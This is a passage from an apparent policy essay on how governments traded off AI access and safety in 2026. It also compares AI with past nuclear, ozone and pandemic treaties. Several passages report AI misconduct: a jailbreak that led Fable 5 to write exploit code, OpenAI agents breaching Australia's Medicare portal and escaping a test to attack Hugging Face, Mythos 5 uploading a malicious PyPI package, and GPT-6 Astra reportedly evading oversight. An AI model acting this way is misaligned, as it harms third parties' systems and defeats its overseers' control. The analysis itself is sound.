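A government that expects AI progress to level off has little reason to worry about disaster or to push for the best models. Belief in slow progress therefore explains demand for cheap, adaptable models better than it explains demand for frontier access. A government that presses hard for the newest model presumably expects that model to matter, so if it disregards the labs' warnings, it probably has another reason.

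Leicht once expected growing capabilities to change minds abroad by themselves. He gave this up after New Delhi, because people who already believe in AI see each new result as confirmation, while sceptics see it as hype. He now expects accidents and economic disruption to be more persuasive, but fears they will come too late for governments to prepare. He would like other countries to buy more American AI, but says middle powers will distrust the pitch as long as only Americans make it. He recommends patient work inside countries such as South Korea, Japan and Canada.

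### Poorer countries as the most exposed

Some researchers accept the warnings but reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the luxury-good argument. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that AI's risks will fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb a shock. ("Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and similar regions.) They also argue that safety work helps a country adopt AI, so governments don't have to choose between the two.

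Their best evidence of exposure is a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a state of emergency and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. More capable AI could make such attacks more frequent and more severe. Their two figures for the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021, 10% of GDP and $4.12 billion, cannot both be right. Africa's yearly output is in the trillions of dollars, so $4.12 billion would be well under 1% of it.

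Greater exposure in poorer countries could cancel the luxury-good effect. In the earlier example of an AI that doubles everyone's consumption, people at a quarter of the American income level would accept up to a 23% risk of death, and Americans up to 9%. Those limits assume that a catastrophe kills everyone. If a catastrophe were instead about two and a half times as likely to kill a person in the poorer country, people in both countries would tolerate the same chance of one. A pandemic that overwhelms weak hospitals could be that unequal, but human extinction would affect every country equally. The exposure argument therefore weakens the stakes explanation for biological and cyber risks, but has little effect on it for the most extreme risks.

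Wiaterek and colleagues support the claim that safety enables adoption by comparing AI with other technologies. They say M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, spread widely because institutional backing and good security reassured its users. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on neglect of local risks. The IAEA, by contrast, builds safety into its help with nuclear technology from the start. They add that clear, stable rules attract foreign investment.

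These cases are plausible, but they mostly concern safety that benefits the buyer. M-PESA's customers wanted to protect their own money, whereas a model's refusal to help spread a virus will not make a Kenyan clinic more likely to adopt it. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority, and the large surveys broadly support this. If so, lack of trust is probably not what holds back adoption there, and safety work would have to help in other ways. Unreliable electricity, high costs and lack of language support are bigger obstacles. Wiaterek and colleagues' argument is strongest for cyber defence and for reliability in public services, where the country that pays for the work gets most of the benefit.

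It also partly answers the influence explanation, because Kenya cannot slow the frontier but can protect its own payment systems and hospitals whatever the labs do. Altman made a related argument in New Delhi, where he said that safety should include the resilience of whole societies and gave the example of pathogens made with the help of open models. But resilience has limits in biology, where Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A poor country that accepted the warnings would therefore have reason to strengthen its own defences and to want safer models from abroad.

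Neither would require it to use less AI. Wiaterek and colleagues want developing countries to help write international rules, partly because a few powerful states might otherwise write them to suit themselves. They accept much of the complaint about power and still think the dangers are real, which shows that distrust of the leading countries can be a reason to engage with AI safety.

### What published argument can show about governments

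Commentary shows which arguments a minister has heard or could easily find, but not how many ministers accept them or which argument decided a particular policy. Much of it also comes from institutions in rich countries. Brookings, in Washington, published Wiaterek and colleagues' article and disclosed alongside it that Google is a donor, while saying that donations do not influence its authors' findings. A sceptic in Nairobi may discount the article because of the Google funding, just as they would discount a speech by Hassabis.

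Leicht's two essays come closer to describing officials' views, but he names none of the sceptical policymakers and generalises from his own impressions. Public statements do not settle whether he is right. In PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Modi calls AI "a transformative power" and says that humans must keep command of it, which suggests he does not expect AI progress to plateau. But he also compares AI to GPS, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver, so he may have had ordinary software in mind. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reports that Modi called for both responsible governance and wide access, but he was hosting the summit, so this may not reflect his private views.

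Commentators who agree that middle powers reject talk about superintelligence can disagree about why. Leicht thinks these countries would themselves point to the money that American companies and the American government stand to make. He contrasts this with the analyst Dean Ball's account, which connects the rejection to a wish to escape American dominance. If the cause is suspicion of sellers, a neutral body's finding that AI is progressing fast should change minds. If governments are instead seeking independence, they would probably resist that finding for as long as it implied buying more American AI, and take it more seriously once a domestic or Chinese model showed the same abilities.

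## What governments did in 2026 when access was cut and when agents caused harm

Officials have to decide quickly what to ask for in an emergency, which can reveal priorities missing from their strategy documents. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. In June and July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into an Australian health data portal and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

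On the whole, governments reacted more strongly to the American order than to the break-ins, and asked for models rather than safeguards. That is what we would expect if they always put access first. But the order was a response to a danger, and many officials who demanded access seem to have done so because they believed the warning.

### Who received Mythos first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding software flaws. They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The programme aimed to repair critical software before comparable capabilities became widely available, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Most of the first partners were American, including government agencies, companies and several banks, but Britain's AI Security Institute could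 also test the model.

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access to the model after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, The Next Web reported. No EU institution could see those findings, and European banks had no access to the model, even though any that ran the same software as an American bank had the same flaws.

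In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools, and asked for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing because of the short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission access to a new model. At the end of the month, Commission officials planned to ask for access to Mythos in person in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

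Anthropic then offered ENISA access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes the talks as being about how ENISA would keep the model secure. The two sides also had to agree on how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model. Both concerns were reasonable, since a stolen copy of Mythos would help attackers and a foreign supplier that can see into an agency's networks is a risk. They were still negotiating when Washington intervened.

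### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against requests for help with hacking or sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

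Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older Claude models kept working. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

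The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the company's account. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

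If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the US government has not published its side. But the company also says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the episode and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. For months, Anthropic had warned that its model was dangerous, and outsiders had wondered about its motives. A foreign ministry reading this account would have noticed that the company now called the danger minor when a government raised it.

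Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade such jailbreaks on four points:

- how much capability the user gains beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack the technique helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily others could discover the technique.

On the company's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point and probably on the second. Other countries would find the scale more convincing if someone other than the developers did the grading. Still, something like it would help them judge whether an American order to cut them off is a proportionate response to a threat, which they can't do at present.

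The order may have had other motives. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who once worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He added that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from the best American models. Others blamed the company, including the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a firm that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

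On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, so foreign programmers got back a model slightly less useful for the defensive work they wanted it for.

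In return for lifting export controls on Fable 5, the Commerce Department obtained promises that Anthropic would look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it also promised early access to new models and computing power for government research. All of these promises benefit American agencies or the industry as a whole. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*. Lutnick may have meant only security, but a French or Kenyan official could reasonably ask what else a model aligned with American interests might do.

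### What other governments asked for

The cut-off came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron, who gave the fullest response, said he had pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to the Associated Press report *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), published in Newsday. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI firms could lose value if they could switch off access like a light. France would also put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

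Macron therefore acknowledged the danger but still demanded access to the model. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, he argued that withholding these models from allies was also dangerous, because governments needed them to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. In his closing press conference at Evian (2026), he also said that democracies had to regulate frontier models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten their security.

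Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, talked mostly about independence. He said in Dublin that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", and told reporters that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needed to catch up on technology, as Sunniva Rose (2026) reported in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*. In the spring, the German central bank had already called for European access to Mythos.

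Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards alongside the US government before the release. Despite that good relationship, the order applied to British nationals as it did to those of other countries.

Less is on record from Asia and Africa. India, Kenya and South Korea were guests at the Evian summit, and Japan is a member of the G7. The Associated Press and Reuters reports from the summit do not mention any of the four asking for the models. India had reacted strongly to Mythos in April, but Macron's summary of the leaders' discussion of digital technology mentioned Prime Minister Modi only for joining a plan to protect children online. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, attended the session on AI.

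This is weak evidence that these governments were indifferent. Reporters at Evian focused on the host, and any of these governments could have raised the matter privately. Kenya was not in the first group of Mythos partners, so it had no place there to lose, and many Kenyan developers choose cheaper models anyway. The loudest demands for access on record came from rich countries. If demanding access were a sign of indifference to risk, the luxury-good argument would imply that the loudest demands should come from poorer countries.

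The order probably had less effect on spending than the speeches suggest. Before 12 June, the EU had already published its technological sovereignty package, and Canada had published its plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the big AI companies. Of the commitments made at the time, only Macron's promise of more funding clearly came later, and he had long championed digital sovereignty. Brookings argued that the Trump administration had badly undermined its own strategy of getting the world to adopt American AI, and that the order had intensified existing ambitions for AI sovereignty. That seems about right, as the order made existing plans much easier to justify.

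European governments also kept working with Washington. In late June the EU and several members or neighbours joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the United States was still restricting their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They were hedging, much as South-east Asian buyers do between American and Chinese suppliers.

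The practical loss had also been small. Fable had been on sale for only three days, every other Claude model still worked, and American customers had lost it too. Governments were reacting mostly to learning that an official in Washington could cut off access on a Friday afternoon without telling them why.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

At Evian, diplomats discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban so that they could use the American frontier models. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, as Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One of their diplomatic sources said the partners could be countries or companies. That left open the most important question, which was who would decide who needed the model. An exemption for Germany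 would let German officials decide, whereas an exemption for a German bank would leave the choice with Washington or Anthropic.

The leaders did not publish a scheme. None of the nine declarations Macron listed at the close was devoted to frontier AI. In a joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Loss of human control is not on that list. Macron did announce a platform for a number of democracies to set common standards and share information about security. He said ministers would finalise it in September.

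Two weeks later the controls on Fable were lifted, which removed the immediate need for an exemption for it. Mythos remained restricted. An American programme kept the phrase "trusted partner", using it for partners who get the most advanced models before the public does. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the executive order of 2 June had set up this programme on a voluntary basis. Under the order, the US government sees certain models first, and a classified threshold determines which ones. In RUSI's view, this quietly removed decisions about access from open politics.

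By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). In August the White House completed its framework for the programme and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. American companies seemed little better informed, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. As of 13 October it was still unclear whether the framework allowed developers to share models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

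France returned to the subject on 9 November, when Macron's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It opens by calling for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and lists the Evian meeting among the earlier efforts it builds on. The list includes a UN Security Council meeting held in September but not a meeting of G7 ministers held the same month. Trusted access is not among the call's three areas of consensus, which are predictable regulation, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous standards for evaluation.

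The EU did better on its own. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" after the American ban, and promised to intensify its discussions. In September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that this came five months after the original announcement. OpenAI, by contrast, had provided GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

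The Commission had threatened to use its AI Act powers, which it gained on 2 August, but it has not said whether the pressure made a difference. The long delay could have come from the American ban, the security terms or caution at Anthropic, and OpenAI's speed suggests that a developer may have its own reasons to cooperate. The Next Web describes the arrangement as an early example of the AI Act at work. That seems to overstate the Act's role, because ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, the Act's powers to evaluate models belong to the Commission, and both companies gave access voluntarily. Nobody has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received or what would happen if it found a serious problem.

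### Why defenders want the dangerous model

Finance ministers asked for access to Mythos despite its danger because attackers and defenders can use it to look for the same software flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first can exploit it or fix it. For this kind of risk, access is a safety measure, and a country refused the model is less safe than it was before the model existed.

The advantage lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. In British tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. At that pace, open models would match the first version of Mythos, which dates from April, between August and November. ENISA began testing in September, so it had at most two months' head start over people with downloaded models, and may have had none. Its head start was longer with Mythos 5, which dates from June and which open models should match between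 October and January on the same estimate. American partners who had the first version in April could use the whole four to seven months.

This somewhat overstates Europe's exposure, because fixes to common software also reach European users. But ENISA was studying the model, not searching the private code of every European bank, so this may also understate the exposure. Either way, a delay of a few months removes much of the value of access, which helps explain why the Europeans were so insistent.

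The demand for Mythos is fairly good evidence that officials believed at least one of the labs' warnings. ENISA has no product to sell with the model, and a finance ministry that thought the warning was a sales pitch would have had little reason to spend months asking for access. This weakens the belief and trust explanations for cyber risk, at least in Europe. But some officials may have wanted the model to check whether Anthropic was exaggerating. The EU said it wanted to study the model's implications, which both sceptics and believers might want to do. Requests for Fable are much weaker evidence, because people want a general-purpose model for ordinary work.

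Loss of control can put a country at risk regardless of its access to AI. In the same week as the announcement about ENISA, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library used by programmers worldwide. Countries were exposed to that package in the same way whether or not their governments had access to Mythos.

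Access for testers still has some value here. OpenAI reportedly says that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, and the European agency ENISA can now check that. But testing gives ENISA only information, not the power to make a developer in California set up its next experiment more carefully. A ministry that subscribes to the model has even less say over the developer.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

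In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian technology magazine Information Age. By November, as the title indicates, the government was planning stricter rules.

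Australia was in a better position than most trailing countries. It has a public body with a mandate to evaluate AI, and it helped found the international network of safety institutes. But neither helps a government respond to an incident it has not heard about, and for about three months officials had no reason to look for damage or warn anyone.

Three things would have helped Canberra. Fixing the flaw in the portal would have kept the agent out, and a strong model could perhaps have found the flaw beforehand, so cyber defence offers some protection against runaway agents as well as criminals. A duty on OpenAI to report the breach promptly would have shortened the delay. Better control of the agent by OpenAI would have prevented the breach altogether. Buying more access to AI would have helped only with finding and fixing the flaw.

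The belief explanation predicts that an accident makes a government more cautious even when it has gained no influence over developers, and Australia's plans are the best example of this so far. If officials believed before the breach that their own rules could make no difference, the breach gave them no new reason to write any. But this is only one case, the plans are not yet law, and a crackdown does not necessarily mean that ministers now fear a catastrophe. The prime minister's complaint fits a simpler reading, in which a foreign company got into a national health system and failed to say so, which could infuriate a government that has no view on superintelligence.

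The content of the rules will matter more than their strictness. A duty to report breaches within days would address what went wrong between Canberra and OpenAI. If Australian agencies could also buy only from developers that had provided evidence of how they contain agents during tests, that would be a clearer sign of concern about loss of control, and it would use the government's leverage as a large buyer.

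### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. The break-in directly concerned many countries because developers on every continent store and download models there, including the open-weight models that trailing countries depend on most.

Europe responded slowly, and as late as November its response consisted mainly of the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Paris Call is the most visible sign of a change in tone. In June Macron had spoken about regulation mostly as a way to keep frontier models out of the wrong hands. Five months later his office published a text about incident reports and verification, which concern what developers do with their own models. The summer's break-ins probably contributed to this change, but it may also have mattered that the Europeans by then had most of the access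 they had asked for.

In Washington, concern about cyberattacks came with tighter control over who could use the models. Axios cites high-profile attacks and the rapid progress of Chinese developers as background to the August framework. In September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Trailing countries can therefore expect lost access and harm from agents to coincide more often, since a serious incident at an American lab gives Washington a reason to restrict the next model.

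### How far the two shocks can be compared

Losing access led mainly to demands for access, along with some for safety. Macron and members of the European Parliament asked for both. The break-ins led to demands for rules and explanations, which came more slowly. Macron was pressing for access within five days of the order, while Australia was still planning its rules two months after it learned of the breach.

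How quickly governments responded is a poor measure of their priorities here. When a model stops working, everyone notices at once, and governments can ask the one official who can turn it back on. A law on AI agents takes months to draft, however urgent ministers think it is. The G7 summit also happened to begin three days after the order and brought Lutnick, Macron and the heads of the labs together. If the summit had taken place in late September, after the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach, the leaders might have discussed runaway agents over lunch instead.

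The events also differed in scale. The order affected users in every country, while the Medicare breach affected one portal and did little direct damage. A government that responds more to the larger event isn't necessarily favouring access over safety. The events involved different governments, too. Australia was not at Evian and France had no health data portal breached, so it's impossible to know how Australia would have pleaded for Fable or how France would have responded to OpenAI. The EU came closest to facing both situations. It took five months to get access to Mythos and about four months to reach the stage of written questions on Hugging Face.

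All the harm in these cases was digital and most of it was reversible, so they don't show how a government would react to a model that could help make a biological weapon. Defenders would gain much less from such a model, because a country cannot repair its citizens' immune systems the way it repairs software. If European ministers demanded that model as eagerly as they demanded Mythos, the demand would be hard to explain as a safety measure.

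The events of 2026 provided almost no test of the stakes explanation in the countries that matter most to it. No poor country is known to have had a breach like Australia's, and the views of poor countries' governments on the June order went largely unreported. Even in Australia, the effect of the breach is hard to separate from the general alarm of 2026. Canada and New Zealand are useful comparisons because they have similar institutions and the same suppliers. If they adopt much the same rules as Australia at about the same time, the Medicare breach probably wasn't what persuaded the Australian government.

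## Past treaties that traded access for restraint

Governments have often asked less advanced countries to give something up for the sake of global safety and offered them technology or money in return. People who design AI agreements borrow from these bargains, especially the nuclear one. Four of these bargains are old enough to show what each side received.

| Case | What the weaker side gave up | What the stronger side promised | Did it deliver? | Did restraint hold? |
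|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Building or acquiring a bomb | Civil nuclear technology and talks on disarmament | Partly | Mostly |
| Ozone, 1987 | CFCs and similar gases, after a delay | Extra time and, from 1991, money | Yes | Yes, with some cheating |
| Influenza, 2011 | Control over virus samples | Money, and a share of vaccines in a pandemic | Money yes, vaccines untested | Yes, but only for influenza |
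| Climate, 1992 | Little at first; since 2015, emissions limits they set themselves | Finance and technology | Late, and the sums are disputed | Partly |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members give up making or acquiring nuclear weapons under Article II and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under Article III. The treaty text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains two main promises in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards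 nuclear disarmament.

The promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are much vaguer than its prohibition on acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count fuel rods to check that a country is keeping its side, but Article IV, on access to peaceful nuclear technology, sets no quantities, and Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline. Article V is more specific. It offers nuclear explosions for civil engineering at a low price that excludes research costs, but it had little effect because using nuclear explosives for projects such as canals never became common.

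In May 1974 India, which had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common limits for sensitive exports. From 1992 the group generally required buyers that the treaty did not recognise as nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. The controls made it harder to use a civil programme to build a bomb. They also let a few suppliers decide how much of the exchange of nuclear technology promised in the treaty was "possible", and made it harder for countries that had kept their promises to buy technology for enriching uranium.

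The Indian politician Jaswant Singh made the best-known case against this system in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. India had tested weapons again that May, and Singh was advising the prime minister. He argued that if nuclear weapons made the five recognised powers safer, those powers could not reasonably call India's weapons a danger. He wanted either disarmament or equal security for everyone. Singh also objected to the members' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, which in his view made the division permanent. The extension also took some leverage away from the countries without weapons, since they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

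Singh objected to who had to accept restraint and did not deny that nuclear weapons were dangerous, so his argument is no precedent for a government that doubts the danger of AI. India also benefited from refusing. It kept its weapons, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule on full inspections in return for commitments that included opening its civil reactors to inspectors.

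The five powers delivered only part of what they had promised. Many countries received reactors, training and radiation technology for medicine. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but none of the five has disarmed.

Restraint has held better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty (doc.surf, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then built a bomb. It is hard to tell how much the offer of civil technology contributed to this restraint. Reactors do not protect a country from invasion, so the American promise to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea was a much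 closer substitute for a bomb. Many other members had little interest in nuclear weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 lets developing countries that used little of these gases meet each limit ten years late. The delay wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out. Most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator, and using CFCs kept the price down. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra cost of switching away from these gases. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

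Compensation seems to have changed both governments' minds, which is good evidence for the stakes explanation. But the treaty also restricts members' trade in the controlled gases with countries outside it, so the growing cost of staying out was another inducement to join.

The fund pays for particular projects, such as converting a factory, so a recipient can see whether the money has arrived and a donor can see whether the factory has stopped using the gas. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, which in 2025 approved $138.2 million for 286 projects in 101 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

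The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund's work since 1991 has ended the production and use of 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each does. CFCs and halons are gone from developing countries. This is the fund's own account, but its critics largely agree. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that developing countries are ahead of schedule in giving up HCFCs, the less damaging gases that first replaced CFCs. The agency worries that HCFC production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014, leaving a surplus that someone could be using without recording it.

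Substitutes made this much easier. Chemical companies could sell HCFCs, and then HFCs, for most of the same purposes, so no country had to give up refrigeration. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them too. Almost all members have met their first targets, and use in developing countries has been falling since 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of this work in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each.

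Scientists could detect cheating without permission to enter factories, because the banned gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, were rising. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

Even this bargain needs regular payment, and the donors have become less generous. In 2023 they agreed to a record sum of about $1 billion for three years, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. For 2027–2029, the treaty's experts estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members approved $695 million, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. That is 41 to 57% of the estimate. Unspent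 money may explain some of the cut, since the Environmental Investigation Agency had complained in 2025 that the fund still had plenty left.

### Influenza samples and the Pandemic Agreement

In the influenza dispute, by contrast, a developing country held what others needed. For decades countries had sent flu viruses to a World Health Organization (WHO) network, which used them to track the disease and prepare vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesia, which H5N1 bird flu had hit hard, stopped sending samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia complained that drug companies got the samples free and patented products that the supplying countries could not afford.

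The American delegation to the WHO's assembly replied that every country had a duty to share viruses "without preconditions". Fidler found Indonesia's claim to own the samples legally plausible at the time, though he thought it relied on the wrong law. The biodiversity treaty it cited protects resources that a country has looked after, and countries do not want to conserve bird flu. America and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and store vaccines, but this did not end the stand-off. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, with the underlying dispute unresolved.

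Indonesia's government evidently believed the warnings about H5N1, since it was demanding a vaccine, but it distrusted other countries' willingness to share. An official in Geneva could not have resolved that distrust by offering more evidence about the virus. A government can therefore hold back from a global safety system even when it knows the system is useful.

The dispute led to the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic with a network of laboratories. Manufacturers that use the network pay a yearly contribution and sign contracts reserving part of their future output for the WHO to distribute. By the framework's fifteenth year, manufacturers had paid $350 million and the WHO had secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That is a small share,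 since Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The contracts are also untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, and a government could still stop a factory from exporting, as several did with COVID-19 vaccines.

The framework covers only influenza. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to extend the same exchange to other pathogens, but they left the terms to an annex, and the agreement can't take effect until they finish it. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals:

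- African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and raw data, and users to accept binding obligations from the start.
- The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different routes of access for different users. It warns that heavy obligations early in research would slow the work and push companies to go around the system.

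Developing countries have focused on making the benefits enforceable. Almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September talks asked for contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). In November Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). When the talks ended on 13 November, the co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

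Their leverage may be weaker than it looks. In 2016 Brazilian law held up foreign access to samples of the Zika virus. The negotiation became pointless once the virus spread to Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect their own samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. Genetic sequences are even harder to withhold, because anyone who has one can copy it. Pakistan responded in November that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for prompt, lawful and traceable access. That is true for a company that worries about lawsuits, but one in a hurry may not wait for lawful access.

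Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, suggests attaching the duty to share benefits to vaccine approval instead of to the use of a sample. Governments cannot reliably prove which sample a company used, but they do decide whether it may sell a vaccine in their country.

### Climate finance
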